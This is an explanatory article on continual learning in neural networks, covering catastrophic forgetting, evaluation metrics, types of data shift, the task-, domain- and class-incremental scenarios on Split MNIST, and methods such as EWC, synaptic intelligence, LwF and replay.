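# Task-, Domain- and Class-Incremental Learning, and Why Domain Shift Matters for Deployed Models

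## Learning from data that changes over time

Continual learning, also called incremental or lifelong learning, is the training of a machine-learning model on data that arrive in stages and whose make-up differs from one stage to the next. In most machine learning, an engineer collects a dataset, trains a model on all of it at once and puts the model to work. The data may then change, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a driving system trained only on summer roads encounters snow. Training a neural network a little more on the new data often destroys much of what it could do before. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies therefore tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals on old and new data together, which takes a great deal of computation.

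### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. Many experiments on continual learning use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, or roughly 6,000 and 1,000 for each digit. Each image is greyscale and measures 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier's input is a list of 784 numbers.

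A neural network turns those numbers into an answer by passing them through layers of simple units. Weights, which are adjustable numbers, set how strongly each unit affects the units in the next layer. The network that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, trained on MNIST has two hidden layers of 400 units each. With ten output units, one per digit, that makes about 478,000 weights. Each output unit k produces a score z(k), and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

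p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), summing over all output units j.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, which here is −log p(correct class). If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer takes a new batch of 128 images, calculates how the average loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the loss.

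Training on small batches works well when the data is shuffled. A random batch of 128 MNIST images contains about thirteen of each digit, so it gives a rough estimate of the best direction for the whole training set. Because the batch contains both 3s and 8s, a step is less likely to improve the model on 3s by making it worse on 8s. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, point out that this condition fails as soon as a learner sees a long run of examples from one problem before the next begins.

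Suppose the network first trains only on zeros and ones, then only on twos and threes. For a softmax classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to a score z(k) is p(k) − 1 if k is the correct class and p(k) if it is not. Zero and one are never correct in the second stage, so every step pushes their scores down, and there are no images of zeros or ones to push them back up. In the hidden layers, weights that helped detect the round outline of a zero also change to reduce the loss on twos and threes.

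### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers knew early on that new training would disturb old learning, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues suggested that the many small weight changes made for a new task might largely cancel out in their effect on older ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found severe forgetting instead. Their network first learned the seventeen "ones" sums, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on seventeen "twos" sums. Within one to five passes through the new sums, its accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five passes later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth pass it was 0%.

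McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, and most later writers call it catastrophic forgetting. The word "catastrophic" contrasts it with how people forget. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives (such as "dax" and "regal"), then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the first list gradually, whereas a network that McCloskey and Cohen trained on a similar pair of lists forgot it abruptly.

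Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. He tried several changes to the design, including prior learning and an extra context signal, but none solved the problem.

Both of these early studies used a strict test that counted an old item as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target. This test doesn't show how much of the old learning was actually lost. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items. Relearning was often very quick, so some of the apparent loss was shallow. French adds that later work found cases where the loss was not shallow.

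Forgetting results from the path that training takes, not from a lack of capacity in the network. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi stress, the same network can usually learn both sets of examples if they arrive mixed together. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Training on the first set ends at a point that suits that set. Training on the second set then moves the network to a point that suits the second, and nothing in the loss steers it towards the region that would suit both. Even a short move can cause severe forgetting, because the space has what French calls "weight cliffs", where a small change in the weights produces a large change in behaviour.

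The shared weights that cause forgetting also let a network generalise. A network can recognise a handwritten 7 it has never seen because the weights that respond to it also responded to thousands of other 7s. Early remedies reduced forgetting by making different inputs use different units, but the network then generalised less well. Prior training on varied material helps in some settings. McRae and Hetherington reported in 1993 that catastrophic interference disappeared in highly regular domains when the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain. New examples in such domains resemble old ones closely enough that learning them does little harm. In 2013, two research groups showed that forgetting was still a problem in the larger deep networks then coming into use.

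Any learning system has to balance stability (keeping what it has learned) against plasticity (learning something new). Freezing all of a network's weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning, while letting them change freely speeds up both. Long sequential training sometimes erodes the ability to learn as well, so a network can lose both stability and plasticity. The value of stability depends on whether the old conditions will return. A car that leaves a snowy region for good no longer needs what it learned about snow, but most cars will go through another winter. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* contrasts continual learning with the neighbouring field of *domain adaptation*, which concentrates on good performance in the new setting, whereas continual learning also requires good performance in the old ones.

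### Contexts, heads and baselines

A *context* is one of the data distributions in the sequence a model is exposed to. Many papers call this a "task", but because the literature uses that word in several senses, van de Ven and colleagues reserve it for cases where the context is always clear to the algorithm. *Task identity* is the label identifying the context an input comes from. A model may have this label during training but not at test time, which makes the problem much harder.

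The design of the network's output layer also depends on whether task identity is available. An *output head* is the set of output units among which the network chooses. A multi-headed network has a separate head for each context, so it must be given the task identity to select the right one. A single-headed network uses the same head for every context.

Experiments in continual learning usually report two reference points. The *fine-tuning baseline*, also called "none" or "single", trains one network on each context in turn, using a loss that covers only the current data and no protection against forgetting. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) describes it as the extreme case of ignoring forgetting altogether. *Joint training* draws every batch from all the contexts at once, so the data are shuffled again. Van de Ven and colleagues gave joint training the same total number of steps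 as the sequential runs, so the gap between the two baselines reflects the order of the data and not the amount of training. A method against forgetting is useful if it closes part of that gap without full access to old data.

### Measuring what a model keeps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a way of recording results that much of the field still uses. After the model finishes training on each context, the experimenter tests it on every context and writes the results in a table. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on context j after training on context i. Here is an invented example with three contexts.

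| After training on | Accuracy on context 1 | Accuracy on context 2 | Accuracy on context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Context 2 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Context 3 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Accuracy on context 1 falls from 0.96 at the top of the first column to 0.62 at the bottom, which shows the model forgetting. The entries above the diagonal give the model's accuracy on contexts it has not trained on yet.

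*Final average accuracy* is the mean of the last row. With T contexts,

ACC = (1/T) × Σ R(T,j), for j from 1 to T.

In the example this is (0.62 + 0.78 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.78. *Backward transfer* compares the last row with the diagonal, that is, with the accuracy on each context just after the model trained on it:

BWT = (1/(T−1)) × Σ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], for j from 1 to T−1.

The sum leaves out the last context because no training follows it. Here backward transfer is [(0.62 − 0.96) + (0.78 − 0.94)] / 2 = −0.25, so the model lost an average of 25 percentage points on the earlier contexts. A positive value would mean that later training had improved performance on them.

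Average accuracy alone can be misleading. A model that adapts less to new data might score 0.96, 0.73 and 0.68 on the three contexts just after training on each, and end with 0.95, 0.72 and 0.68. Its average is also 0.78, but its backward transfer is only −0.01. It forgets almost nothing but learns the later contexts poorly. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi describe an extreme case in which a model with 0% accuracy on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as a model with the scores reversed.

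For this reason some papers, including *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction*, also report learning accuracy, the mean of the diagonal. Final average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus (T−1)/T times backward transfer. For the first model above, that is 0.95 − (2/3) × 0.25 = 0.78.

An experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato shows why it is useful to look at learning accuracy and backward transfer separately. They made twenty contexts of 1,000 MNIST digits each, with the digits in each context rotated by a fixed angle. With one pass through each context, the fine-tuning baseline ended at an average accuracy of 0.53 and a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, average accuracy fell to 0.43 and backward transfer to −0.40. The formula gives a learning accuracy of about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five, so the extra passes helped the model learn each context, but the additional forgetting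 outweighed that gain. On shuffled data, the same extra passes raised accuracy from 0.83 to 0.89.

### Three ways the data can shift

None of these measures describes what has changed in the data. Statisticians distinguish three basic kinds of change, though real cases often mix them. In the notation used here, X is the input, Y is the right answer and P is probability.

*Covariate shift* is a change in how often different inputs occur, P(X), while the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, when a phone's owner catches a cold, the phone's speech recogniser receives hoarser speech, but the correct transcript for any given recording doesn't change.

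*Label shift* is a change in how common each answer is, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. In winter, a larger share of a doctor's patients have influenza, but influenza causes the same symptoms as in summer. This can make a model less accurate even if it has forgotten nothing. Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. If 5% of patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of having it. If 30% of patients have influenza, that chance is about 77%. A model that keeps its summer estimate will miss many winter cases.

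*Concept shift* is a change in the right answer for the same input. The same lunch at the same price may count as expensive in one decade and cheap thirty years later. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato don't use the term, but they allow for the same input to have different targets in two tasks, with a task description to determine which target applies. Without that description, no model can be right in both contexts from the input alone, and joint training does not help because the examples contradict each other. Backward transfer is also a poor measure when the old answers are permanently out of date, since it penalizes a model for no longer giving them.

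In task-incremental learning, a model learns a series of tasks and is always given the identity of the current one. In domain-incremental learning, the task stays the same but its context changes, and the model isn't given a label for the context. In class-incremental learning, the set of possible classes grows, and the model must distinguish between classes that it never saw together during training.

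## Split MNIST set up in three ways

The differences between task-, domain- and class-incremental learning are easiest to see when the data stay the same and only the test changes, which Split MNIST allows. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) introduced this benchmark, which divides the ten MNIST digits into five pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7, and 8 and 9. A network trains on the pairs in this order, without going back to earlier ones. Each pair is one context.

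### One image, three questions

Suppose the network has trained on all five pairs, and an experimenter shows it a new image of a 2.

In task-incremental learning, the experimenter also supplies the task identity (here, that the image comes from the pair 2 and 3), so the network only has to choose between those two digits.

In domain-incremental learning, the network receives only the image and has to decide whether it shows the first or the second digit of a pair. The first digits are all even and the second digits are all odd, so the network is telling even from odd. It can do this without knowing which pair the image belongs to.

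In class-incremental learning, the network also receives only the image, but it has to identify the digit. Since each digit belongs to only one pair, identifying the digit also identifies the context.

A problem of this kind is therefore task-incremental if the network is given the task identity at test time. Otherwise, it is class-incremental if the network has to infer the task identity, and domain-incremental if it does not.

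| Scenario | Task identity at test time | Question about the image of a 2 | Mapping to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Known | Is it a 2 or a 3? | X × C → Y |
| Domain-incremental | Unknown, and not needed | Is it even or odd? | X → Y |
| Class-incremental | Unknown, and must be inferred | Which of the ten digits is it? | X → C × Y |

The last column gives the formal definitions that van de Ven and colleagues published in 2022. A mapping is a rule that gives one output for each input. X is the set of possible images, C is the set of five contexts, and Y is the set of labels within a context, "first" and "second". In task-incremental learning, the mapping takes an image and a context and returns a label. In class-incremental learning, it takes only an image and returns both a context and a label. There are 5 × 2 = 10 combinations of context and label, one for each digit. For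 example, the second context and first label together mean the digit 2.

The mappings also show that whether two images belong to the same class depends on the required output as well as on what the images show. In domain-incremental learning, the correct output for both 0 and 2 is "first", so a network that can't tell them apart can still classify both correctly. In class-incremental learning, 0 and 2 have different outputs, so confusing them is an error.

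"First digit of its pair" is a contrived category, and even more so in the experiments of van de Ven and colleagues. They paired the digits at random in each run, so the first digits were usually an arbitrary set of five rather than the even numbers. They acknowledge that datasets split by class are less realistic as tests of domain-incremental learning. Their supplement gives a more natural example, in which a network first sees cats and chickens, then dogs and ducks. For a picture of a dog, the task-incremental question is "dog or duck?", the domain-incremental question is "mammal or bird?", and the class-incremental question is "cat, chicken, dog or duck?"

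In everyday life, learning several musical instruments is task-incremental, because the player always knows which instrument they are playing. Learning to recognise the same objects indoors and outdoors is domain-incremental.

### How the available answers change the result

Knowing the context can turn a network's wrong answer into a right one without changing the network. Suppose a network with ten output units gives an image of a 2 a score of 2.0 for "2", 0.5 for "3", 3.0 for "8" and 0 for each of the other seven digits. Its answer is "8" if it chooses among all ten digits, but "2" if the context limits the choice to "2" and "3".

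In task-incremental learning, the softmax function covers only the units for 2 and 3:

p(2) = exp(2.0) / [exp(2.0) + exp(0.5)] = 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.82.

The network answers "2", which is correct. In class-incremental learning, softmax covers all ten units. Each of the seven zero scores adds exp(0) = 1 to the total, which comes to 7.39 + 1.65 + 20.09 + 7 = 36.12. Now

p(8) = 20.09 / 36.12 = 0.56, and p(2) = 7.39 / 36.12 = 0.20.

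The network answers "8", which is wrong.

Adding up the probabilities by pair shows where the error lies. The pair 2 and 3 receives 0.25 of the total probability, while the pair 8 and 9 receives 0.58. Within the first pair, the digit 2 gets 0.82 of the probability, and 0.25 × 0.82 gives the 0.20 found above. The network can still tell a 2 from a 3, but it has put the image in the wrong context. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues divide class-incremental learning into the same two parts, predicting within a context and inferring the context, and report that inferring the context is often harder.

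Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, describe a similar error. A network that has trained on the first four pairs sees a 1 and answers "7", a digit it met more recently. It can still get the answer right if it may choose only between 0 and 1. They also trained networks on Split MNIST with all ten digits as possible answers and restricted the choice to the right pair only at test time. This restriction alone made methods that failed badly in the ten-way test look about as good as the rest.

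Training can also differ between the two set-ups. When all ten output units are active, training on eights and nines keeps lowering the score for "2". A multi-headed network uses only the units for 8 and 9 at that stage, so the output weights for 2 and 3 don't change, and forgetting can come only from changes in the shared hidden layers. Zenke and colleagues chose separate heads to avoid what they called "crosstalk between digits at the readout layer". That was a reasonable way to study forgetting in the hidden layers, but it removed part of the problem that a ten-way classifier faces.

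Task identity reveals more about the answer when each context contains fewer classes. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) point out in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* that if a context contains only one class, knowing the context is the same as knowing the answer.

### One head for every pair

The domain-incremental version of Split MNIST needs only two output units, one for "even" and one for "odd", which all five digit pairs share. In the first context, the even unit is correct for zeros and the odd unit for ones. In the second, the even unit is correct for twos and the odd unit for threes. If the finished network gives an image of a 2 a score of 1.2 for "even" and 0.4 for "odd", softmax gives "even" a probability of 0.69, and the answer is right. The scores don't identify which pair the digit belongs to, but the network only has to tell even from odd.

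With this head, each unit is correct for about half the images in every context, so training doesn't steadily suppress either one the way it suppresses the units for old digits in the ten-unit network. Instead, forgetting happens because training changes which features the network connects to each answer. A closed loop is a good sign of an even digit when the choice is between 0 and 1, or between 6 and 7, but it is little use for telling 8 from 9, since both contain a loop. Training on eights and nines can therefore weaken or reverse the connection between loops and "even", and the network may then call a 0 odd.

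The scenarios produce different results even without any special method. In the main experiment of van de Ven and colleagues, the fine-tuning baseline ended at an average accuracy of 84% in the task-incremental version, 60% in the domain-incremental version and 20% in the class-incremental version. Guessing would give 50%, 50% and 10%. A network would score 20% in the class-incremental version if it got every image of the last pair right and every other image wrong.

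### From output heads to scenarios

Before 2018, researchers who distinguished between such setups usually did so by output head. Chaudhry and colleagues defined this distinction most exactly. After training on k contexts, a *single-head* evaluation lets the network choose among all the labels in contexts 1 to k, while a *multi-head* evaluation limits the choice to the labels of the image's own context. They thought single-head evaluation was more practical, because multi-head evaluation needs an extra signal at test time to show which labels to consider.

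Farquhar and Gal went further and argued that continual learning is usually unnecessary if the context is known, because training a separate classifier for each context would generally give better results. This is a fair objection to using multi-headed Split MNIST as a test of forgetting, but it doesn't make task-incremental learning pointless. Separate classifiers need more storage as contexts accumulate, and none can benefit from what the others have learned. Van de Ven and colleagues think the aim in this scenario should be to do better than separate networks by sharing knowledge between tasks.

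According to *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), a network in the multi-headed setting learns several functions whose parameters overlap. Success in this setting does not show that the network has learned one function that covers all the data.

The three scenarios first appeared in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2018), which proposed a new method. Van de Ven and Tolias wanted to compare their method with others but found that published results were not comparable. For example, context-dependent gating, which switches off a different random set of hidden units in each context, had a reported large improvement over other methods, but it needs the task identity at test time and those methods had worked without it. Van de Ven and Tolias therefore sorted experiments by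 whether the network receives the task identity at test time and, if it doesn't, whether it has to infer it.

Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) explained in *Three scenarios for continual learning* that the older distinction was not enough, because the number of heads describes the network's design rather than the conditions of the test. A network with a single head can still use the task identity, for example through gating in its hidden layers. This can work better than separate heads. On permuted MNIST, which scrambles the pixels differently in each context, van de Ven and colleagues later found that a network with no other protection against forgetting reached 91% accuracy with gating and 79% with separate heads.

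The older distinction also uses one name for two different problems. Split MNIST with a single-headed network is class-incremental if the network has ten output units and domain-incremental if it has two. The two-unit version was new in 2018, and Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, credit it to van de Ven and Tolias. The ambiguity matters because the older terms are still in use. *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference* (2023) describes runs of Split MNIST with both a multi-head and a single-head set-up, and also uses "single-head" for permuted MNIST, where every context has the same ten answers. Readers can't tell from the term alone whether the output units stand for answers that all contexts share or for classes that each belong to one context.

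### Definitions based on probability

Hsu and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same three categories, and both groups presented their work at a NeurIPS 2018 workshop on continual learning. Hsu's group based its categories on the statistics of the data rather than on what the network knows at test time. It compared an old task with a new one on the distribution of inputs, P(X); the distribution of answers, P(Y); and the label space, which is the set of possible answers.

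| Category of Hsu and colleagues | P(X) differs | P(Y) differs | Label space differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-incremental learning | No | No | No |
| Incremental domain learning | Yes | No | No |
| Incremental class learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incremental task learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In incremental class learning, the label space stays the same even though new classes keep arriving, because Hsu and colleagues treat all ten digits as one set of labels from the start. How often each label is correct changes between contexts. In the first context, "0" and "1" are each correct for about half the images, and the other eight labels are correct for none.

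The two sets of definitions agree about the three versions of Split MNIST but differ on other problems. In incremental domain learning, Hsu and colleagues require the label distribution, P(Y), to stay the same across contexts. The two-unit version of Split MNIST roughly meets this condition, because about half the images in each pair of digits show the even one. The condition is useful in an experiment because it ensures that only the inputs change.

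Deployed models rarely meet this condition. Suppose a model detects one disease in chest scans, and 5% of patients have the disease at the first hospital and 20% at the second. The possible answers are the same at both hospitals, and the model doesn't need to know which hospital a scan came from, so van de Ven and colleagues would define this as domain-incremental learning. In the scheme of Hsu and colleagues, it fits the pattern of incremental class learning, because P(X) and P(Y) differ but the label space doesn't, even though there is no new class to learn. The looser definition from van de Ven and colleagues suits such cases better. However, it allows a study of domain-incremental learning to mix covariate shift with label shift, so a reader who wants to know why a model's performance declined has to check how common each answer was in each domain.

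The two groups also define task-incremental learning differently. Hsu and colleagues require separate label spaces, as when the old task is to sort images into five classes and the new one is to predict a number. Van de Ven and colleagues require only that the network is given the context. A driving system with a sensor that reliably detects snow has the same possible outputs in all weather, so it doesn't fit Hsu and colleagues' definition. But the sensor always provides the context, so the system could switch to a separate network for snow. Access to the context matters more for choosing a method, because it makes it possible to avoid forgetting by design.

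### Gradual change, returning contexts and mixtures

In their 2019 report, van de Ven and Tolias assumed clear boundaries between contexts during training and wrote that without such boundaries the three scenarios "no longer apply". The 2022 paper dropped this restriction and defined the scenarios only by the mapping a network must learn, which can be the same whether the data change suddenly or slowly.

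To describe slow change, van de Ven and colleagues separate two things that earlier work had treated as one. The *context set* is the collection of distributions from which data can come, such as the five pairs of digits. The *data stream* is the order in which examples arrive. Each example i in batch t comes from context c with some probability p(c), and these probabilities can vary from batch to batch:

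example i of batch t ~ Σ p(c) × D(c), summing over all contexts c,

where D(c) is the data distribution of context c. In ordinary Split MNIST, one of the probabilities is always 1 and the others are 0.

The supplement describes a version of Split MNIST without sharp boundaries, made up of 10,000 batches of 128 images. The first 500 batches contain only zeros and ones. Over the next 1,000 batches, twos and threes steadily replace them, so at batch 1,000 an average batch has 64 images from each pair. Each later pair then appears alone for 1,000 batches before the next pair gradually replaces it. Zeros and ones start to return at batch 8,500, and the last 500 batches contain only those digits.

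The model is tested on the same three questions at the end of this stream, and their order of difficulty doesn't change. The fine-tuning baseline reached 97% in the task-incremental, 75% in the domain-incremental and 43% in the class-incremental version. All three figures are higher than with sharp boundaries, probably because many batches mix two pairs of digits and because the first pair returns before the test.

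Researchers often call learning from such a stream "task-free", a term that is easily confused with the three scenarios. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues stress that whether training is task-based or task-free is independent of the scenario. "Task-based" means that the training data arrive one context at a time with clear boundaries, while "task-incremental" means that the network is given the context at test time. A stream can therefore be both task-free and task-incremental, as in the version that reached 97%.

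Contexts can also be continuous. If the context is the angle at which an image has been rotated, the sum in the formula becomes an integral. Several things may change at once, as when the digits arrive in pairs and each image is also rotated. An experimenter can then choose one of the three scenarios for the digits and one for the angle, which gives nine combinations. If the network has to identify the digit without being given the angle, the problem is class-incremental in the digits and domain-incremental in the angle. A hospital model faces this combination when it has to recognise a newly added disease on images from a new scanner. If the network also has to identify the angle, the problem is class-incremental in both.

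#### What the network knows during training

The three scenarios specify what information a network receives at test time, but not what it receives during training. In class-incremental Split MNIST, the training label usually identifies the context, because an image labeled "2" can only come from the pair 2 and 3. The label doesn't help in domain-incremental learning, where "even" is a correct answer in every pair, so a network may move from one domain to the next without any signal that the domain has changed.

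Some methods can't work without such a mark. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), for example, estimates which weights were important for a context and then penalises changes to them. Hsu and colleagues point out that it needs a signal when a context ends, because it makes the estimate and stores the weights at that moment. In the gradual version of Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues had to treat every 100 batches as a new context to replace the missing boundaries. They left EWC out because running it so often would have taken too much computation.

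Two domain-incremental studies can therefore use the same data and test while one gives its methods much more help than the other. A method that relies on known boundaries may suit a hospital that records when it changed its scanner, but it would be harder to use on a car that drives from rain into sleet. For this reason, van de Ven and colleagues recommend that domain-incremental studies always report whether context labels or boundaries were available during training. Their main experiments supplied context identity during training in all three scenarios, but the domain-incremental version of the gradual experiment did not.

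### An objection: instances and classes

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2020) objected in *An Appraisal of Incremental Learning Methods* that the three scenarios are not clearly distinct as concepts. They argued that so many studies use the word "task" for any batch of new data that almost every scenario could count as task-incremental.

Luo and colleagues preferred a division that *CORe50* (2017) had introduced along with an object recognition dataset. In the *instance-incremental* scenario, a model receives new examples of classes it already knows, for instance under different lighting. In the *class-incremental* scenario, it receives examples of new classes. In the third scenario, it receives both, which they consider the most common case in real environments.

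The complaint about the word "task" is justified, and van de Ven and colleagues themselves later called the term problematic and replaced it with "context". The distinction behind the word is still useful, because the instance-and-class division doesn't always separate problems that behave differently. In Split MNIST, every stage brings two new digits, so the sequence is class-incremental under this division whether or not the network knows the pair at test time.

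Luo and colleagues' categories do not record whether a method was evaluated with multiple heads or a single head, but results in their survey show how much this matters. The survey lists the accuracy that Chaudhry and colleagues obtained with one method under both kinds of evaluation. On MNIST it was 99.3% with multiple heads and 82.5% with a single head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, it was 74.2% and 34.0%. The new classes arrived in the same way in both cases, and accuracy fell with the change in evaluation. Luo and colleagues themselves note that a multi-head classifier is more accurate but needs the task identity in advance.

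When twos and threes arrive in Split MNIST, they are new classes if the network has to identify the digit, but new instances of known classes in the two-unit version, where it classifies digits as even or odd. The correct description therefore depends on which outputs the network should give, which the mappings X → Y and X → C × Y specify. *Batch-level Experience Replay with Review for Continual Learning* (2020) records that a 2020 competition based on CORe50 had a track called "Multi-Task New Classes", which suggests that "new classes" was not a sufficient description on its own.

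The instance-and-class division is still useful for describing how a dataset grows, and it included a category for mixed problems five years before the 2022 paper addressed them. Van de Ven and colleagues note that benchmarks with new instances usually correspond to domain-incremental learning and those with new classes to class-incremental learning, but an experimenter can turn either kind into a task-incremental problem by supplying the context.

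### When the right answer changes

In domain-incremental learning, the network has to learn a single mapping X → Y, which gives one answer for each input. This works under covariate shift, but under concept shift it may be impossible for any training method to make the network right in every context.

Suppose the right answer for an input x is a in one context and b in another, and x appears equally often in both. Answering a or b is right in only one context, and any other answer is wrong in both, so the network is wrong about x at least half the time. Choosing randomly between a and b doesn't help. If the network answers a with probability r and b with probability 1 − r, its chance of being right is r/2 + (1 − r)/2 = 1/2 for any r.

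The lowest possible error rate on x is lower when one context is more common. If x comes from the first context in 90% of cases, always answering a gives an error rate of 10%. In general, if a fraction q of the appearances of x come from the first context, the lowest possible error rate on x is the smaller of q and 1 − q. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how many inputs have conflicting answers. If 20% of inputs have them and the two contexts are equally common, the overall error rate is at least 10%.

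In the extreme case, the network must answer "first" to a 0 and "second" to a 1 in one context, and the reverse in the other. Joint training on both contexts ends with a probability of 0.5 for each answer, since every image appears equally often with each label. The scheme of Hsu and colleagues has no category for this change, because none of its three columns covers whether the right answer for a given input has changed. The images and the label space are the same in both contexts, and the two answers remain about equally common, so the problem falls in the row for non-incremental learning.

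A network that knows the context can classify every image correctly because the mapping X × C → Y allows a different answer in each context. Van de Ven and colleagues associate concept shift with task-incremental learning because the learner often has to be told that the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

Without that information, the model has to infer the context or give up one of the answers. If the input x is the same in both contexts, the model has to infer the context from something else, such as the date or other inputs that arrive at about the same time. For example, you can tell whether a lunch is expensive from its price and the year, but not from the price alone. Inferring the context also brings back the difficulty that domain-incremental learning normally avoids, because learning to recognise a growing number of contexts is itself a class-incremental problem.

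Giving up one answer is reasonable when the old context has ended for good, as with prices from thirty years ago. It is worse when both contexts continue, as when two hospitals use different thresholds to diagnose the same disease. A single model that sees only the scan will then be wrong by one hospital's standard whenever a case falls between the two thresholds.

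## Which methods still work when task identity is withheld

Some methods that almost eliminate forgetting when a network is given the task identity barely reduce it when the identity is withheld. The best controlled evidence for this comes from 2022 experiments by van de Ven and colleagues, who tested twelve methods on Split MNIST and eleven of them on the harder Split CIFAR-100 benchmark, covering all three scenarios.

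Split CIFAR-100 randomly divides CIFAR-100's 100 classes into ten contexts of ten classes each. In the task-incremental version, the network chooses among the ten classes of a known context. In the class-incremental version, it chooses among all 100 classes. In the domain-incremental version, it predicts only the class's position within its context, from first to tenth, so each answer covers ten unrelated classes.

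All the methods used the same basic network as far as possible, with the same batch size and amount of training. On Split CIFAR-100, the network began with five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges. The researchers trained these layers beforehand on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with different classes, and then froze them. They ran each Split MNIST experiment 20 times and each Split CIFAR-100 experiment 10 times, randomly regrouping the classes each time.

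Methods that store old images could keep 100 per class. That is under 2% of the training images in MNIST but 20% in CIFAR-100, which has only 500 per class. Other methods train a generative model, a network that produces new examples resembling its training data. These methods could use up to three times as many weights.

### Separate parts for each context

The simplest protection against forgetting is to give each context its own weights. For Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues trained five small networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units and about 89,000 weights. Together, the five are slightly smaller than the single network that the other methods used. At test time, the task identity determines which network is used. Training on a new pair of digits never changes the other networks, so nothing is forgotten.

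Context-dependent gating switches off different hidden units in each context. This only partly separates the contexts, because any two still share some weights. The method works only in task-incremental learning.

### Protecting important weights

Parameter regularisation uses one network for everything and discourages changes to the weights that mattered for earlier contexts. The best-known example is EWC, which adds a penalty to the loss in every context after the first:

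loss = loss on new data + λ × Σ ½ F(i,k) × [θ(i) − θ*(i,k)]², summing over all weights i and earlier contexts k.

Here θ(i) is the current value of weight i, θ*(i,k) is its value at the end of context k, F(i,k) is its importance for that context, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two weights with importances 4 and 0.01 have both moved by 0.5. Before multiplying by λ, the first adds ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 to the loss and the second adds about 0.001. Training can therefore change the second weight much more freely.

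The importance F comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predictions change when a weight changes slightly. For one weight and one image, the computer squares the slope of log p for each possible answer, then averages the squares, weighting each by the probability the network gives that answer. It then averages the result over the context's training images. If F is zero, a tiny change in that weight doesn't change the predictions.

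This estimate treats each weight separately, although changes in two weights can cancel out or reinforce each other. It also describes only small changes around the saved values, but later training may move the network far from them.

Synaptic intelligence (SI), which Zenke and colleagues introduced along with Split MNIST, estimates importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, it multiplies the change in a weight by the downward slope of the loss, which gives roughly the amount by which that change reduced the loss. A weight that increases by 0.02 where the slope is −0.5 gets a credit of 0.01. At the end of the context, SI divides each weight's total credit by the square of the distance the weight has moved, plus a small constant that prevents division by a number near zero. It adds the result to a running total Ω(i), and the penalty in the next context is

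γ × Σ Ω(i) × [θ(i) − θ*(i)]², summing over all weights i,

where θ*(i) is the weight's value at the end of the previous context and γ sets the strength.

### Preserving old answers

Functional regularisation constrains the network's answers instead of its weights. Learning without forgetting (LwF) saves a copy of the network before each new context. When the twos and threes arrive, the copy assigns each image probabilities for the old answers, "0" and "1". The network then learns both to classify the new images correctly and to reproduce the copy's probabilities.

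The copy of the old network might give an image of a 2 a probability of 0.7 for "0" and 0.3 for "1". Both answers are wrong, but the probabilities depend on which strokes the old network associated with each digit. Reproducing them helps preserve those associations. To make small probabilities count for more, LwF divides all scores by 2 before applying softmax. Scores of 4 and 0 would normally give probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, but dividing first gives 0.88 and 0.12.

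LwF needs no old images, but a related method, functional regularisation of the memorable past (FROMP), does. It stores the images the network was least certain about and discourages changes in the network's outputs for them. FROMP needs so much computation that van de Ven and colleagues could run it only on Split MNIST.

### Replay

Experience replay, the simplest form of replay, keeps a random selection of old images and mixes them into later training. In these experiments, each step on Split MNIST used 128 new images and 128 stored ones. When the network was training on its Nth context, the loss was

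(1/N) × loss on new images + (1 − 1/N) × loss on stored images.

In the fifth context, the stored images account for four-fifths of the loss, so all five pairs of digits get about the same weight.

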